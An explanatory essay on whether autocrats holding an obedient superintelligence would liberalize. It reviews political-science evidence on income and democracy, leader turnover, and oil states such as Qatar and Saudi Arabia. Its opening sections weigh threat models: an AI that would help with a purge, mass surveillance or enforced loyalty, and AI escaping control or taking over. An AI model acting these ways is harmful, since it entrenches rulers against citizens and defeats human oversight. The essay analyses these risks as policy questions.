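# Whether autocratic rulers would liberalize under superintelligent abundance and reflection

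## The question and what it assumes

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove its rulers through free and competitive elections. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Many autocracies still hold elections and have parliaments and courts. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews two scholarly views of these institutions. Some scholars think authoritarian rulers undermine them, while others think rulers keep them to appease the elite and repress everyone else.

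People who study advanced AI disagree about what would happen to an autocratic state if its rulers controlled a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some expect wealth, safety and good advice to make the regime freer and kinder. Others expect a ruler who no longer needs his citizens' work or consent to entrench himself, making his control harder to reverse, perhaps permanently.

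### The scenario

The question assumes that a ruler or ruling party holds a superintelligence that is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its controller wants, whether or not that is good. It also assumes that output grows enormously and that no rival, at home or abroad, can overthrow the regime. All of these assumptions are open to dispute.

Intent alignment is an unsolved technical problem. A 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, assumes that AI reliably obeys its operators and concedes that this is "a tall ask". If the AI doesn't obey, the ruler's wishes stop mattering because it pursues something else. If it does, it would help with a purge as readily as with famine relief. *Alignment to evil*, another 2026 forum post, raises the worry that authoritarians could capture a project set up to solve alignment, which could lead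 to a dystopia.

Estimates of the growth differ by orders of magnitude. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect the people who decide society's direction to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. The blogger Peter McCluskey, in *Beating China to ASI* (2025), assumes only that AI will matter about as much as the industrial revolution, or a bit more. A ruler could spend the gains McCluskey assumes on palaces and armies and still want more. It is harder to imagine him spending all the wealth that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, though people's wants may grow too.

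The scenario does not apply to an autocrat who still faces armed rivals, because he would have the old reasons for fear. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* (a 2026 forum post) holds that an aligned superintelligence could defeat any opposition, by the same reasoning that others use to argue that a misaligned one could defeat humanity. A commenter replied that "strong default" overstates the case. Rivals might also act before the superintelligence exists. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would respond to a rival building one by attacking its data centres with cyberweapons or bombs. An autocrat who got through such a period might then be secure.

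### Why the answer matters

Many people who favour a race to superintelligence want to get there before an autocracy does, while many who favour going slowly fear that AI will escape human control. To compare these dangers, we have to estimate how good or bad the future would be under an autocrat.

An invented example shows how expectations about autocrats affect the case for racing to build AI. Suppose a democracy that races has a 30% risk of losing control of its AI. If everyone slowed down, the risk would fall to 10%, but an autocrat would finish first. Suppose also that a future under democratic control has a value of 100, a future lost to the AI has a value of 0, and a future under the autocrat has a value of V. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, and going slowly is worth 0.9 × V. The two options are equal when V is about 78. Two people who agree on every technical fact could therefore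 disagree about racing. One who expects the autocrat to become benevolent might set V at 90 and oppose it, while one who expects permanent tyranny might set V at 10, or below zero, and support it.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives V a high value. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he concludes that the choice between the Chinese legislature, the US constitution and Meta's corporate charter for settling post-superintelligence politics matters too little to justify reducing humanity's chance of survival. McCluskey concludes with only a slight preference for an American developer. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the forum user Tomás B. asked whether anyone had written a justification for the usual assumption that control by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than control by the US government.

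It is easy to make only half of the comparison. The 2026 post *China won't win the AI race* suggests that a party preoccupied with holding power has a strong motive to stop a rogue AI, so people who fear rogue AI might prefer that China lead. A commenter objected that the same party could use AI to enforce loyalty and automate ideological conformity. The author agreed and admitted to having been vague about this. That vagueness is about V, the quantity the recommendation depends on.

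The zero in the calculation is also in doubt. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than a takeover by a person using AI. He reasons that people willing to seize the world are more likely than most to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and that humans are more prone than AI to sadism and revenge. But he is writing about someone who seizes power over the world, and the selection for dark triad traits may be weaker for a ruler who inherited his office or was chosen by a party committee.

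### Four meanings of liberalization

"Liberalization" can mean any of four changes, and people on both sides of this dispute slide between them:

- Better material provision: citizens get more income, housing, medicine and leisure.
- More personal freedom: citizens can speak, worship, travel and live as they like with less interference.
- Shared power: people other than the ruler gain a say that he cannot simply override. Its strongest form is democratization, a move to competitive elections that can remove the rulers.
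- A change in the ruler's terminal values, which are the things he wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else.

A regime can make its citizens rich without giving them freedom or power, and without its ruler changing his aims. Suppose a president gives every household a large house, a generous income and medical care that keeps its members healthy past the age of 100. His AI reads every message they send and blocks their exit visas if they mock him, and no court or assembly can overrule him. What he wants most is still what he wanted when the country was poor, which is for his family to rule it for a thousand years. His citizens have the highest standard of living in history, but no more freedom or power than their grandparents had. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that, if the powerful allowed it, people could be far better off than today's very richest and still have no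 political power.

Other mixtures are possible. A ruler might grant personal freedom without sharing power, letting people say what they like because nothing they say can hurt him. He might come to care deeply about his citizens and cancel elections for that reason, convinced that he and his AI know better than the voters. He might also loosen censorship to please foreign investors, with no change in his terminal values.

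Terminal values are the hardest of the four to observe, because people with different ones often behave alike. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of health, wealth and autonomy. Nearly everyone favours these, largely because they help with almost any goal, so agreement about them hides disagreement about the goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the agreement to break down once such goods are plentiful and people start to optimise for what they want for its own sake. Similarly, a ruler who builds hospitals today may care about the sick, or he may need healthy workers and soldiers. We can tell which from his conduct only once he no longer needs the workers or soldiers.

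### The hope and the case against it

Those who expect an autocrat's rule to soften have four grounds:

- Economic development makes countries more likely to become and stay democratic, a claim that political scientists call modernization theory, so an enormous rise in output should push an autocracy the same way.
- Rulers repress people largely out of fear of losing power, so a ruler whom nobody can overthrow has less reason to do it.
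- A ruler who already has all he wants for himself will spend much of what is left on other people.
- A superintelligent adviser would improve the ruler's values by helping him to reflect, that is, to examine them with better information and arguments and be willing to change them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that "a surprising number of readers" of their drafts thought even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of leading to a mostly-great future, meaning one that achieves most of the value it could have. On this view, the dictator would work out what is truly valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that view. They don't say how many readers held it, and the people asked to comment on drafts of a philosophical essay don't represent any wider group. The readers' prediction was also about how good the future would be, so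 a dictator could fulfil it without ever sharing power.

Alexander's case rests on security and abundance. He argues that China's leader, Xi Jinping, put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody can revolt against someone who controls a superintelligence. With so much wealth available, any ruler who is not a sadist could let people enjoy it and take the AI's advice on the rest, and Alexander thinks Xi is not a sadist. McCluskey's *Beating China to ASI* reaches a similar conclusion: given superhuman advice on how to help people, a secure leader would need only a little altruism, and most leaders who are not psychopaths would mostly help. Yet McCluskey also expects that few of the likely candidates would submit to voters if they could suppress any rebellion. So both men are predicting material provision and personal freedom. Of the four grounds for hope, only modernization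 theory predicts democratization, and it is based on economies that ran on human work.

The opposing argument starts from that work. It holds that rulers shared power because they needed people, and that superintelligence would end this need. Rulers have needed workers to produce and pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, all of whom could withhold their cooperation. The LessWrong post on *Extreme power concentration* mentions soldiers who could refuse and officials who could stall, and predicts that AI agents will be far more loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a state in which AI that obeys the dictator performs the key functions of government. It adds that if labour's share of income shrinks, then without redistribution most income goes to the owners of capital and land, and others find it ever harder to win back influence through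 hard work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that replacing human labour and thought weakens both explicit controls over institutions, such as voting, and the implicit controls that come from institutions depending on people. This can happen without a coup, because a government that draws its revenue from machines can neglect its citizens without breaking a law. In an autocracy, where voting was never much of a control, citizens have mostly the implicit kind. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings would lose their effectiveness, and that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after his death, which until now has been the only limit that every dictator faced.

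*Position* (2026), a position paper on taxing AI, compares the result to a rentier state, which is funded by a resource such as oil rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. The comparison is useful, but the paper exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". Both monarchies have spent oil money on their citizens while keeping power to themselves, so they are closer to the invented president than to a ruler who lets his people starve.

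The hopeful argument from security and the argument from lost need both assume that nobody can threaten the ruler. He then has less reason to jail his critics, but also less reason to grant them a vote. Both arguments could be right, in which case people would have more personal freedom but no share of power. Neither argument shows what a ruler would do when he has no practical reason to act either way. 80,000 Hours finds the grounds for hope plausible but not especially compelling, and notes that spite and fanatical ideology would remain even if a ruler had no rational motive for repression.

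### Why the evidence is indirect

No government has ever controlled a superintelligence, and no ruler has been beyond all threat of overthrow, so all the evidence comes from a world without these conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if liberal values spread over the past few centuries because societies that held them did better economically, there is no reason to expect the trend to continue once human labour has no economic value. McCluskey argues more broadly that experts living before the industrial revolution would have been fairly surprised by its political effects, including mass voting and the welfare state, and that people now should expect similar surprises.

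Indirect evidence can still test parts of each argument. Statistics across many countries can show whether autocracies tend to become democratic as they grow richer, though all those countries needed workers. Oil states are closer to a state with superintelligence because their rulers can collect revenue without much help from citizens, but they still rely on human soldiers and officials. Histories of single regimes trace the order of events more closely than statistics and can show what particular rulers did as they became wealthier and safer, but there are few such cases.

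Records of past transitions can help distinguish rulers who chose democracy from rulers who miscalculated and lost control. This matters because a superintelligent adviser would presumably prevent such miscalculations. Value surveys can show whether people who grow up in security come to care more about freedom, but most respondents are ordinary citizens, and a ruler may respond to security differently.

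Formal models, unlike history, let a theorist remove the ruler's need for labour, or his fear of revolt, and work out what a self-interested ruler would then do. The answer depends on the motives written into the model, so it cannot settle whether a real ruler would be generous. Current uses of AI by autocracies show choices rulers have actually made, but these rulers still have enemies, and their systems are much weaker than a superintelligence. Experiments on AI advice can measure whether talking to a chatbot changes someone's opinions and whether the change lasts, but the participants, unlike a ruler, do not have to give up power if they are persuaded.

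Only philosophical argument can address the full scenario, with its unlimited wealth and superhuman advice. It can show, for example, that a ruler who learned what is good would not necessarily do it. How often actual rulers would do it is an empirical question.

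## Cross-country statistics on income and democracy

Most rich countries are democracies and most poor ones are not. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, reports that in 1999, 94% of countries with an income above $10,000 per head held free and competitive elections, compared with 18% of those below $2,000. If economic development causes this pattern, as modernization theory holds, an autocrat who uses superintelligence to enrich his country also undermines his own regime, but if something else causes it, he can enrich the country without losing power.

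### Why development might lead to democracy

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out the modern version of the theory in 1959. He expected industry, cities, wealth and education to grow together and to bring democracy with them. He meant this as a tendency, so one poor democracy such as India does not refute it.

Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, reviews the mechanisms that Lipset and others have proposed. Most of them work by making citizens more able or more eager to demand power:

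- Factories bring workers together, and they can then form unions and strike. A government that needs them for a mass army may offer them votes.
- Wealth shifts from land to factories and then to skills and ideas, which are harder to seize. Rulers may have to give taxpayers a say in order to get revenue.
- Schools teach people to communicate and organise. Treisman cites an estimate that the spread of primary education produced half of the worldwide increase in democracy between 1870 and 2000.
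- Jobs that call for personal judgement may lead people to value freedom more.

All of these depend on human work to some degree, so full automation would weaken them. Lipset also proposed a mechanism that does not depend on work. He thought the upper classes would stop resisting democracy once the country was so rich that redistribution made little difference to them. Superintelligent abundance should strengthen this effect more than any other. But Treisman doubts that it has mattered much. A poor majority could take everything the rich have, not just the part the rich would hardly miss. And in many past transitions, revolutions or generals removed the rulers, rather than a wealthy elite agreeing to step aside.

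Boix accepts Lipset's mechanism but notes that greater wealth also makes the poor less interested in redistribution. He expects the resistance of the rich to fall faster than the demands of the poor, so that democracy still comes, "except, perhaps, for extremely high levels of per capita income", which are the levels relevant to superintelligent abundance.

### Whether wealth creates democracies or only preserves them

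In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi pointed out that two processes could explain why rich countries tend to be democracies. Wealth might turn dictatorships into democracies. Or dictatorships might fall for reasons unrelated to income, while wealth keeps democracies from collapsing. In the second case, rich democracies would accumulate even if growth never caused a dictatorship to fall.

Przeworski and Limongi studied 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 and concluded that higher income helps democracies survive but does not cause dictatorships to democratize. *Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes, 2003), which disputes this conclusion, reports the figures from this line of research. Among democracies with incomes below $1,000 per head, about 12% collapsed each year, while none collapsed above $7,000. The yearly chance that a dictatorship would become a democracy rose from under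 1% in the poorest countries to 6% in those with incomes between $6,000 and $7,000, then fell to about 3% above that. Przeworski and Limongi found no income at which a dictatorship was fairly sure to end.

Boix and Stokes object that the last two of these rates rest on very few cases. Above $7,000, the data contain 644 years of democracy and only 35 years of dictatorship, counting each country separately. A 3% rate over 35 years amounts to one transition, and a second would have doubled the rate. There may also be few rich dictatorships because growth had already turned most growing dictatorships into democracies at lower incomes.

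Their second objection is that the data start too late. Of the 20 countries that entered the data with incomes above $4,000, 17 were already democracies, so the study missed any part that growth had played in their transitions. Boix and Stokes therefore extended the data back to 1850. For the period before 1925, they estimate that the annual chance of a transition rose from below 5% at an income of $1,000 to above 20% at $3,500. After 1945, it rose much more slowly with income. They also argue that the earlier work ignored outside forces, above all the Soviet Union, which kept fairly developed countries in Eastern Europe under dictatorship. When they left out Soviet-controlled countries, the estimated effect of income on the survival of dictatorships roughly doubled.

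### Comparing countries with themselves

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) made a more basic criticism in *Income and Democracy*. They compare the United States with Colombia. The United States is both richer and more democratic, which seems to support Lipset, but something in the two countries' very different histories could have made it both rich and democratic without the wealth causing the democracy. A more telling test is whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer.

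The statistical method for doing this is called fixed effects. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate an equation of this form:

democracy now = α × democracy in the last period + γ × log of income in the last period + country effect + period effect + error

The country effect is a separate constant for each country. Colombia's absorbs everything about the country that stays the same throughout the data, such as its colonial past. The period effect absorbs changes that affect all countries at once. The number of interest, γ, measures how a country's democracy score responds when its own income changes.

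Acemoglu and colleagues applied this to 150 countries between 1960 and 2000, using a democracy score from 0 to 1 based on Freedom House ratings. Without country effects, γ was 0.072 and clearly different from zero. With country effects, it fell to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, so they found no evidence of an effect. They also found none when they looked at income changes that came from outside a country, such as growth among its trading partners, or at changes over the whole twentieth century.

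Over 500 years, however, the countries that grew most did become more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that at critical moments, including European colonisation, societies set off on different paths, some leading to prosperity and democracy and others to poverty and dictatorship. On this account, an autocracy that suddenly grew rich through AI would still have its old institutions, and we would have no reason to expect the money to change them.

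Fixed effects have a weakness of their own, which Jess Benhabib, Alejandro Corvalan and Mark Spiegel raised in 2011. Democracy scores have a maximum, which Spain reached in the early 1980s. Its economy kept growing but its score could not rise, and years like these make income look irrelevant to democracy. According to Treisman's *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (2011), an average of about 18% of countries have had a perfect score since 1900 on Polity, a widely used index that runs from −10 to +10. When Benhabib and his co-authors allowed for the maximum and used more data, the link between income and democracy reappeared.

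Boix got a similar result with data going back to 1820, when hardly any country was democratic. Income still mattered when he included country and period effects. He estimates that doubling income raises democracy by about 0.2 in the long run, on a scale from 0 to 1, although his coefficient implies about 0.14 if he used natural logarithms. Past income helped predict later democracy in his data, but past democracy did not help predict later income. He attributes the weaker results for 1960 to 2000 partly to the Cold War, when the superpowers often protected friendly dictators from their own citizens.

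These replies make it hard to maintain that income has never mattered. The colonial explanation also leaves a lot unexplained. Treisman calculates that colonial history and the origin of a country's legal system together predict less than a fifth of the variation in today's regimes. But the replies rely heavily on the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the effect was largest. Governments then needed millions of factory workers and conscripts, whom a ruler with a superintelligence would not need.

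### How large the effect is

Treisman used data beginning in 1820 to estimate how much income affects the probability that a non-democracy becomes a democracy within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. He included fixed effects for countries and years. He measured income in base-10 logarithms, so each coefficient gives the change in probability associated with a tenfold rise in income.

| Period | Added probability of competitive elections | Added probability of liberal democracy |
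|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 5 years | 0.103 | 0.070 |
| 10 years | 0.369 | 0.129 |
| 20 years | 0.692 | 0.227 |

An autocracy with an income of $10,000 per head is 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to introduce at least minimally competitive elections within 20 years. For liberal democracy, which also requires individual rights and checks on the government, the difference is only 23 points, with a standard error of 13 points, so the true difference could be zero. Over a single year, income makes almost no difference to either outcome.

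Doubling a country's income per head raises its base-10 logarithm by 0.301. Multiplying that by the coefficient of 0.692 gives a rise of about 21 percentage points in the chance that an autocracy introduces competitive elections within 20 years. If the chance were 10% at $5,000 per head, it would be about 31% at $10,000. The chance of becoming a liberal democracy would rise by about 7 points. Over one year, the chance of competitive elections would rise by less than half a point.

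A thousandfold rise in income raises its base-10 logarithm by 3, so Treisman's equation implies that the chance of competitive elections would rise by 3 × 0.692 = 2.08, or 208 percentage points, which is impossible. The equation adds the same amount of probability for every tenfold rise in income. That may be a fair approximation between $1,000 and $10,000, but it cannot hold far beyond the data.

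A curved equation would keep the answer below 100%, but the answer would still be uninformative. No country has ever been near $10 million per head, so the result at that income would depend on which curve the statistician chose. The data already suggest that extra income has less effect in richer countries. Boix and Stokes estimate that each extra $1,000 adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a transition at low and middle incomes, but only about half a point above $6,000.

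There is little evidence even at today's incomes. Treisman finds that the only countries ever to pass an income of about $25,000 per head are democracies, a few dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. Singapore is therefore the only autocracy in his data to become that rich without oil, and it has not democratized. China was still below $15,000 in 2016, in a range where autocracy is common.

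### Why a change of leader matters

Treisman explains the long delay between wealth and democracy with what he calls conditional modernization theory. Development makes a country ready for democracy, but the regime changes only when some event disturbs it. Such events are unlikely in any one year but much more likely over 20 years. They include economic crises and military defeats, though he finds that these have an effect only when they bring down the ruler.

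Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, uses Spain as his leading example. Income per head quadrupled there between 1939 and 1975 under the dictator Francisco Franco, but the regime remained brutal and arbitrary. A few years after Franco died of old age, Spain had one of the highest democracy scores in the world.

He lists 21 dictators under whom income per head rose above $6,000. In 16 cases the country's Polity score rose in the decade after the dictator left. The average rise across all 21 was 8.1 points on the 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for all countries that were not democracies. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases are not independent. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and the Soviet Union all changed as communism collapsed in Europe, and the Allies imposed democracy on West Germany after Hitler.

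Dictators' natural deaths provide a better test because their timing is close to random, usually unrelated to the state of the economy or the strength of the opposition. Treisman looked at the ten years after 100 such deaths. Countries with an income of $10,000 per person raised their democracy scores by 0.19 more, on a scale from 0 to 1, than countries with an income of $1,000 per person. In decades when no leader left office, the difference was 0.00.

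That zero is partly a result of how the groups are defined, because democratization often removes the ruler, and a country that democratized this way could not appear in the group where no leader left. In his main regressions, Treisman addresses this by counting a period as one without an exit if the country's democracy score rose before its leader left and not afterwards. Income still had an effect after leaders left and no clear effect when they stayed.

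One reason is that some of the new leaders in a developing country are more educated and liberal, and they tend either to introduce democracy or to lose power, which leaves hardliners in office. The share of autocrats with a college degree is 58% in their first year in power and 36% in their thirtieth. Rulers who go on to serve 17 years or more do not respond to their country's income even in their first year. But Treisman also finds that new autocrats are more likely than established ones to increase repression.

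Economic growth helps an incumbent autocrat by making him more popular and giving him money for patronage and police. In Tunisia, income per head nearly doubled between 1987 and 2009 under President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who stayed in power until protests drove him out in 2011. Treisman thinks that dictators like Ben Ali promote growth to survive and unintentionally prepare their countries for democracy after they are gone.

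Superintelligence would change both parts of this process. Very fast growth could keep a ruler popular for decades. He might also never have to hand over power, because medicine might greatly extend his life and AI might protect him from plots and revolts.

Suppose a ruler has a 5% chance each year of dying or losing office. His chance of being gone within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If AI and better medicine cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the 20-year chance falls to 2%. Treisman's figure of 0.69 for competitive elections comes from data on rulers who regularly died or lost office. If income had an effect only when the leader changed, and that effect shrank in proportion to the chance of a change, 0.69 would fall to about 0.02.

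The ruler's death might not help either. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could preserve a dictator's values after he dies, in which case no new leader would arrive with his own education and opinions. A less extreme ruler could use AI to find an heir who would change nothing, which Franco failed to do.

A ruling party, by contrast, might keep replacing its leaders even if none of them died. Treisman finds the most significant effect of income after regular, peaceful exits, so a party with working term limits would keep one of the best triggers for democratization. But its new leaders would still have to want reform and get it past their colleagues. Treisman also finds the clearest results in military and personal dictatorships.

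A change of leader can also help citizens to act together. Treisman notes that people join a revolt only if they expect many others to join, and a ruler's fall can give them all a signal to act. Even then, AI surveillance could stop them from organising. Treisman believes that modernization eventually undermines even autocrats who rule by manipulating information, but admits the age of AI "may have surprises in store".

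### When richer citizens choose activism over work

Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy*, offer a different explanation for income's inconsistent effect on democracy. They think higher income reduces democracy in poorer countries and increases it in richer ones, so a study that looks for a single effect finds none.

In their model, citizens divide their time between paid work and political activism, while a ruling elite spends resources to resist them. Citizens want both material goods and political rights, and the more they have of either, the less they value getting more of it. Higher pay therefore has two opposing effects on activism. An hour of protest costs more in lost wages, but the goods those wages would buy matter less to someone who already has plenty.

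Which of these is stronger depends on how quickly goods lose value to people as they get richer. Suppose wages rise by 1%, so an hour of work buys 1% more. If being richer makes each good worth 2% less to a worker, relative to political rights, an hour's pay is worth about 1% less to him than before, and he will protest more. If each good loses only 0.5% of its value, an hour's pay is worth about 0.5% more, and he will work more. Debowicz and colleagues expect the first case among rich people and the second among poor people.

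They tested this on data from 1960 to 2010, using fixed effects and Polity scores rescaled to 0–100. Each additional $1,000 of income per head was associated with a fall of 0.83 points below $40,000 and a rise of 0.10 points above it. At those rates, a country that grew from $10,000 to $40,000 per head would have to reach about $300,000 to return to its original score.

The income at which democracy stops falling and starts rising is uncertain. Debowicz and colleagues tried several turning points and focused on those that best fit a fall followed by a rise. With V-Dem, another index of democracy, the pattern was not statistically significant for a turning point of $40,000 but was for $50,000 and $70,000. Fitting a smooth curve gave a turning point of about $150,000. Their finding for poorer countries also conflicts with Treisman's finding that autocracies become more likely to democratize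 as incomes grow from $1,000 to $10,000. Almost all non-oil countries with very high incomes are already democracies, so the rise at high incomes is weak evidence about what a rich autocracy would do.

Debowicz and colleagues' model is more useful for thinking about a country where AI does all the work. In the model, citizens spend all their time on activism when wages are very low, because political rights also bring them a share of the country's resources. People who had lost their jobs to AI would likewise be free to protest full-time. If the ruler also gave them a generous unconditional income, they would value additional goods very little and political rights a great deal.

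Whether they would get those rights is another matter. The level of rights in the model is

p = p₀(1 − γ) + √(γx/R)

where p₀ is the level at the start, γ is the proportion of rights in dispute, x is the time citizens spend on activism, and R is the resources that the two sides are fighting over. Once citizens spend all their time on activism, x cannot rise any further, but AI could make R enormously larger. If R grows a hundredfold, the last term shrinks to a tenth of its size, because an elite with more to lose spends more on resisting. If R keeps growing, citizens are eventually left with little beyond the rights that nobody disputes.

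The formula also assumes that the elite's methods of repression stay the same. If AI made each unit of spending on repression a hundred times as effective, the last term would again shrink to a tenth of its size.

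## Wealth without citizens' work in the oil states

Nearly all the growth in those statistics came from human work. Oil states are the closest existing test of what happens when a country's income doesn't depend on its citizens' work, because a small workforce, much of it foreign, can produce most of that income.

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, traces the current meaning of "rentier state" to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied it to states that receive substantial rents from abroad. A rent is income far above the cost of producing what is sold. Hazem Beblawi's stricter 1987 definition adds that the rents go directly to the state and that only a few people help generate them, while everyone else distributes or uses them. Both men thought such a government would be less accountable because it did not need to collect taxes. A country whose economy runs on superintelligence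 might need nobody to generate its income, so some writers on AI predict an "intelligence curse".

### Three kinds of rich country

In Treisman's account, which runs to 2016, countries with incomes above about $25,000 per head fall into three groups: developed democracies, dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. He measures income in 2011 dollars, so the threshold is roughly $36,000 in today's dollars. WorldAtlas lists IMF estimates for 2026 of $173,708 per head in Singapore, $112,312 in Qatar and $97,858 in the sultanate of Brunei. Mappr, a website that maps statistics, puts all six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman and the United Arab Emirates) above $42,000 in 2025. None of the six has legal political parties. Our World in Data calls a country a "closed autocracy" if its citizens cannot choose their government or legislature in multi-party elections.

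The pattern is less clear than it was. Turkey produces little oil and holds multi-party elections that researchers at V-Dem do not consider free and fair, yet the IMF puts its income per head above $40,000. The IMF and Treisman's source calculate income differently, so Turkey may not have crossed his income threshold, but Singapore may no longer be the only rich autocracy without oil. Guyana began pumping oil in 2019 and now has an income of $95,477 per head. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as resource-curse theories predict, though a few years is a short test.

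Income per head also exaggerates what people in some oil states receive. The Media Line reports a UN comparison in which Qatar had the highest income per head in the Arab world but ranked third in the region, and 38th worldwide, for the goods and services people consume.

These rich autocracies distort the correlation between income and democracy across countries. From 1973 it became erratic, and in some years it vanished. When Treisman leaves out countries producing more than $2,000 worth of oil and gas per person, the correlation stays between 0.40 and 0.68.

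### How oil may protect a ruler

The most common explanation is that oil revenue lets a ruler cut taxes and spend more on citizens, who then have less reason to demand a say. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that tested part of this idea. Villagers assigned to a "taxation" condition monitored public officials more closely, while those in a "windfall" condition did not. Surveys in 15 African countries similarly found that where resource revenue rose, people thought the state enforced taxes less, and they demanded democracy less. But the cross-country statistical evidence is fragile, which Ross thinks may be due to poor data on government revenue.

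Oil may also make rulers more afraid of sharing power. Oil wells are easy to seize and impossible to move abroad, so a ruling family that lost control of the government could lose its fortune as well. In several formal models, oil makes office more valuable, and rulers spend more to keep it. Some of that money goes to police and soldiers.

Alternatively, oil may make a country rich without the social changes that usually come with wealth. Oil exports push up the exchange rate, which makes the country's other exports expensive and holds back manufacturing. Without textile and clothing factories, fewer women take paid jobs. Treisman finds that major oil producers also have less educated populations than their incomes would suggest. He therefore thinks that the Gulf monarchies became rich without modernizing, and that they do not contradict modernization theory. But if money alone does not make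 a country more democratic, money from AI should not either, which weakens the hope that AI will have the same effect as past growth.

### Whether oil really keeps autocrats in power

According to Ross, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely. No country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico has successfully democratized since 1960.

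Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, raised the same objection to comparisons like these that Acemoglu and colleagues had raised about income, so they compared each country with itself over time, using data from as early as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight became less democratic as resource income rose. Democracy and resource income rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo's fixed-effects regressions showed no resource curse either.

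Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They point out that no country produced $100 worth of oil per head before 1918, and only four did as late as 1949, so most of the two centuries provide little evidence about oil. A handful of international companies also kept much of the profit until governments nationalized their oil industries in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

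Andersen and Ross let their estimate of oil's effect differ before and after around 1980, and found that oil held back democracy in the later period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per head, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

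They also object to studying oil producers without a comparison group. Many oil producers became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, which Haber and Menaldo counted as evidence against a curse. But countries without oil moved much further toward democracy during the same years, so oil may still have slowed democratization in the countries that had it.

This reply is convincing about the timing but less convincing about the cause, because Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalization was responsible. Their estimates of the effect are also small. If the effect of oil changed in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it changed in 1984, the fall is 4.7 points. They think both figures are too low because their data include democracies, which oil does not seem to harm.

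Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, go further and argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, as did Indonesia, while those in Africa had mixed results. Smith and Waldner regard the small Gulf states as a case of survivorship bias, because a neighbour might have absorbed a tiny emirate without oil, which would then be missing from the data. They find no curse after correcting for this bias.

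If they are right, oil is a poor general explanation of autocracy. The monarchies would still matter here because they have the largest incomes and the least need for citizens' work. But they also share a region, hereditary rule and powerful foreign protectors, and six similar countries are too few to separate the effects of these factors from those of oil.

### Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait

Roughly nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling, health care, water and electricity, and many have government jobs and state help with housing. They are not allowed to form political parties or criticise the emir. In 2012 a court sentenced the poet Mohammed al-Ajami to life in prison for his poetry, and he served about four years before the emir pardoned him.

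Qatar's ruling family offered citizens a small share of power without being forced to, and later took it back easily. The 2003 constitution promised elections for two-thirds of an advisory council. The government held the first election in 2021 but excluded some citizens because of their ancestry. In 2024 the emir proposed returning to a fully appointed council, and about 90% of voters approved the change in a referendum.

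Daily life has changed more in Saudi Arabia. King Salman announced in 2017 that women would be allowed to drive, cinemas reopened the next year, and in 2019 adult women gained the right to travel without a male guardian's permission. These reforms gave Saudis real personal freedom, but the king and the crown prince still decide which freedoms to allow. Weeks before the driving ban ended, police arrested women who had campaigned against it, including Loujain al-Hathloul, who spent almost three years in prison. In 2022 a court gave Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, 34 years in prison for her posts on Twitter, though judges later shortened the sentence.

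Saudi Arabia has also started taxing its people without giving them a vote. It introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled the rate in 2020. No serious challenge followed, which suggests that low taxes were not all that kept Saudis from demanding representation.

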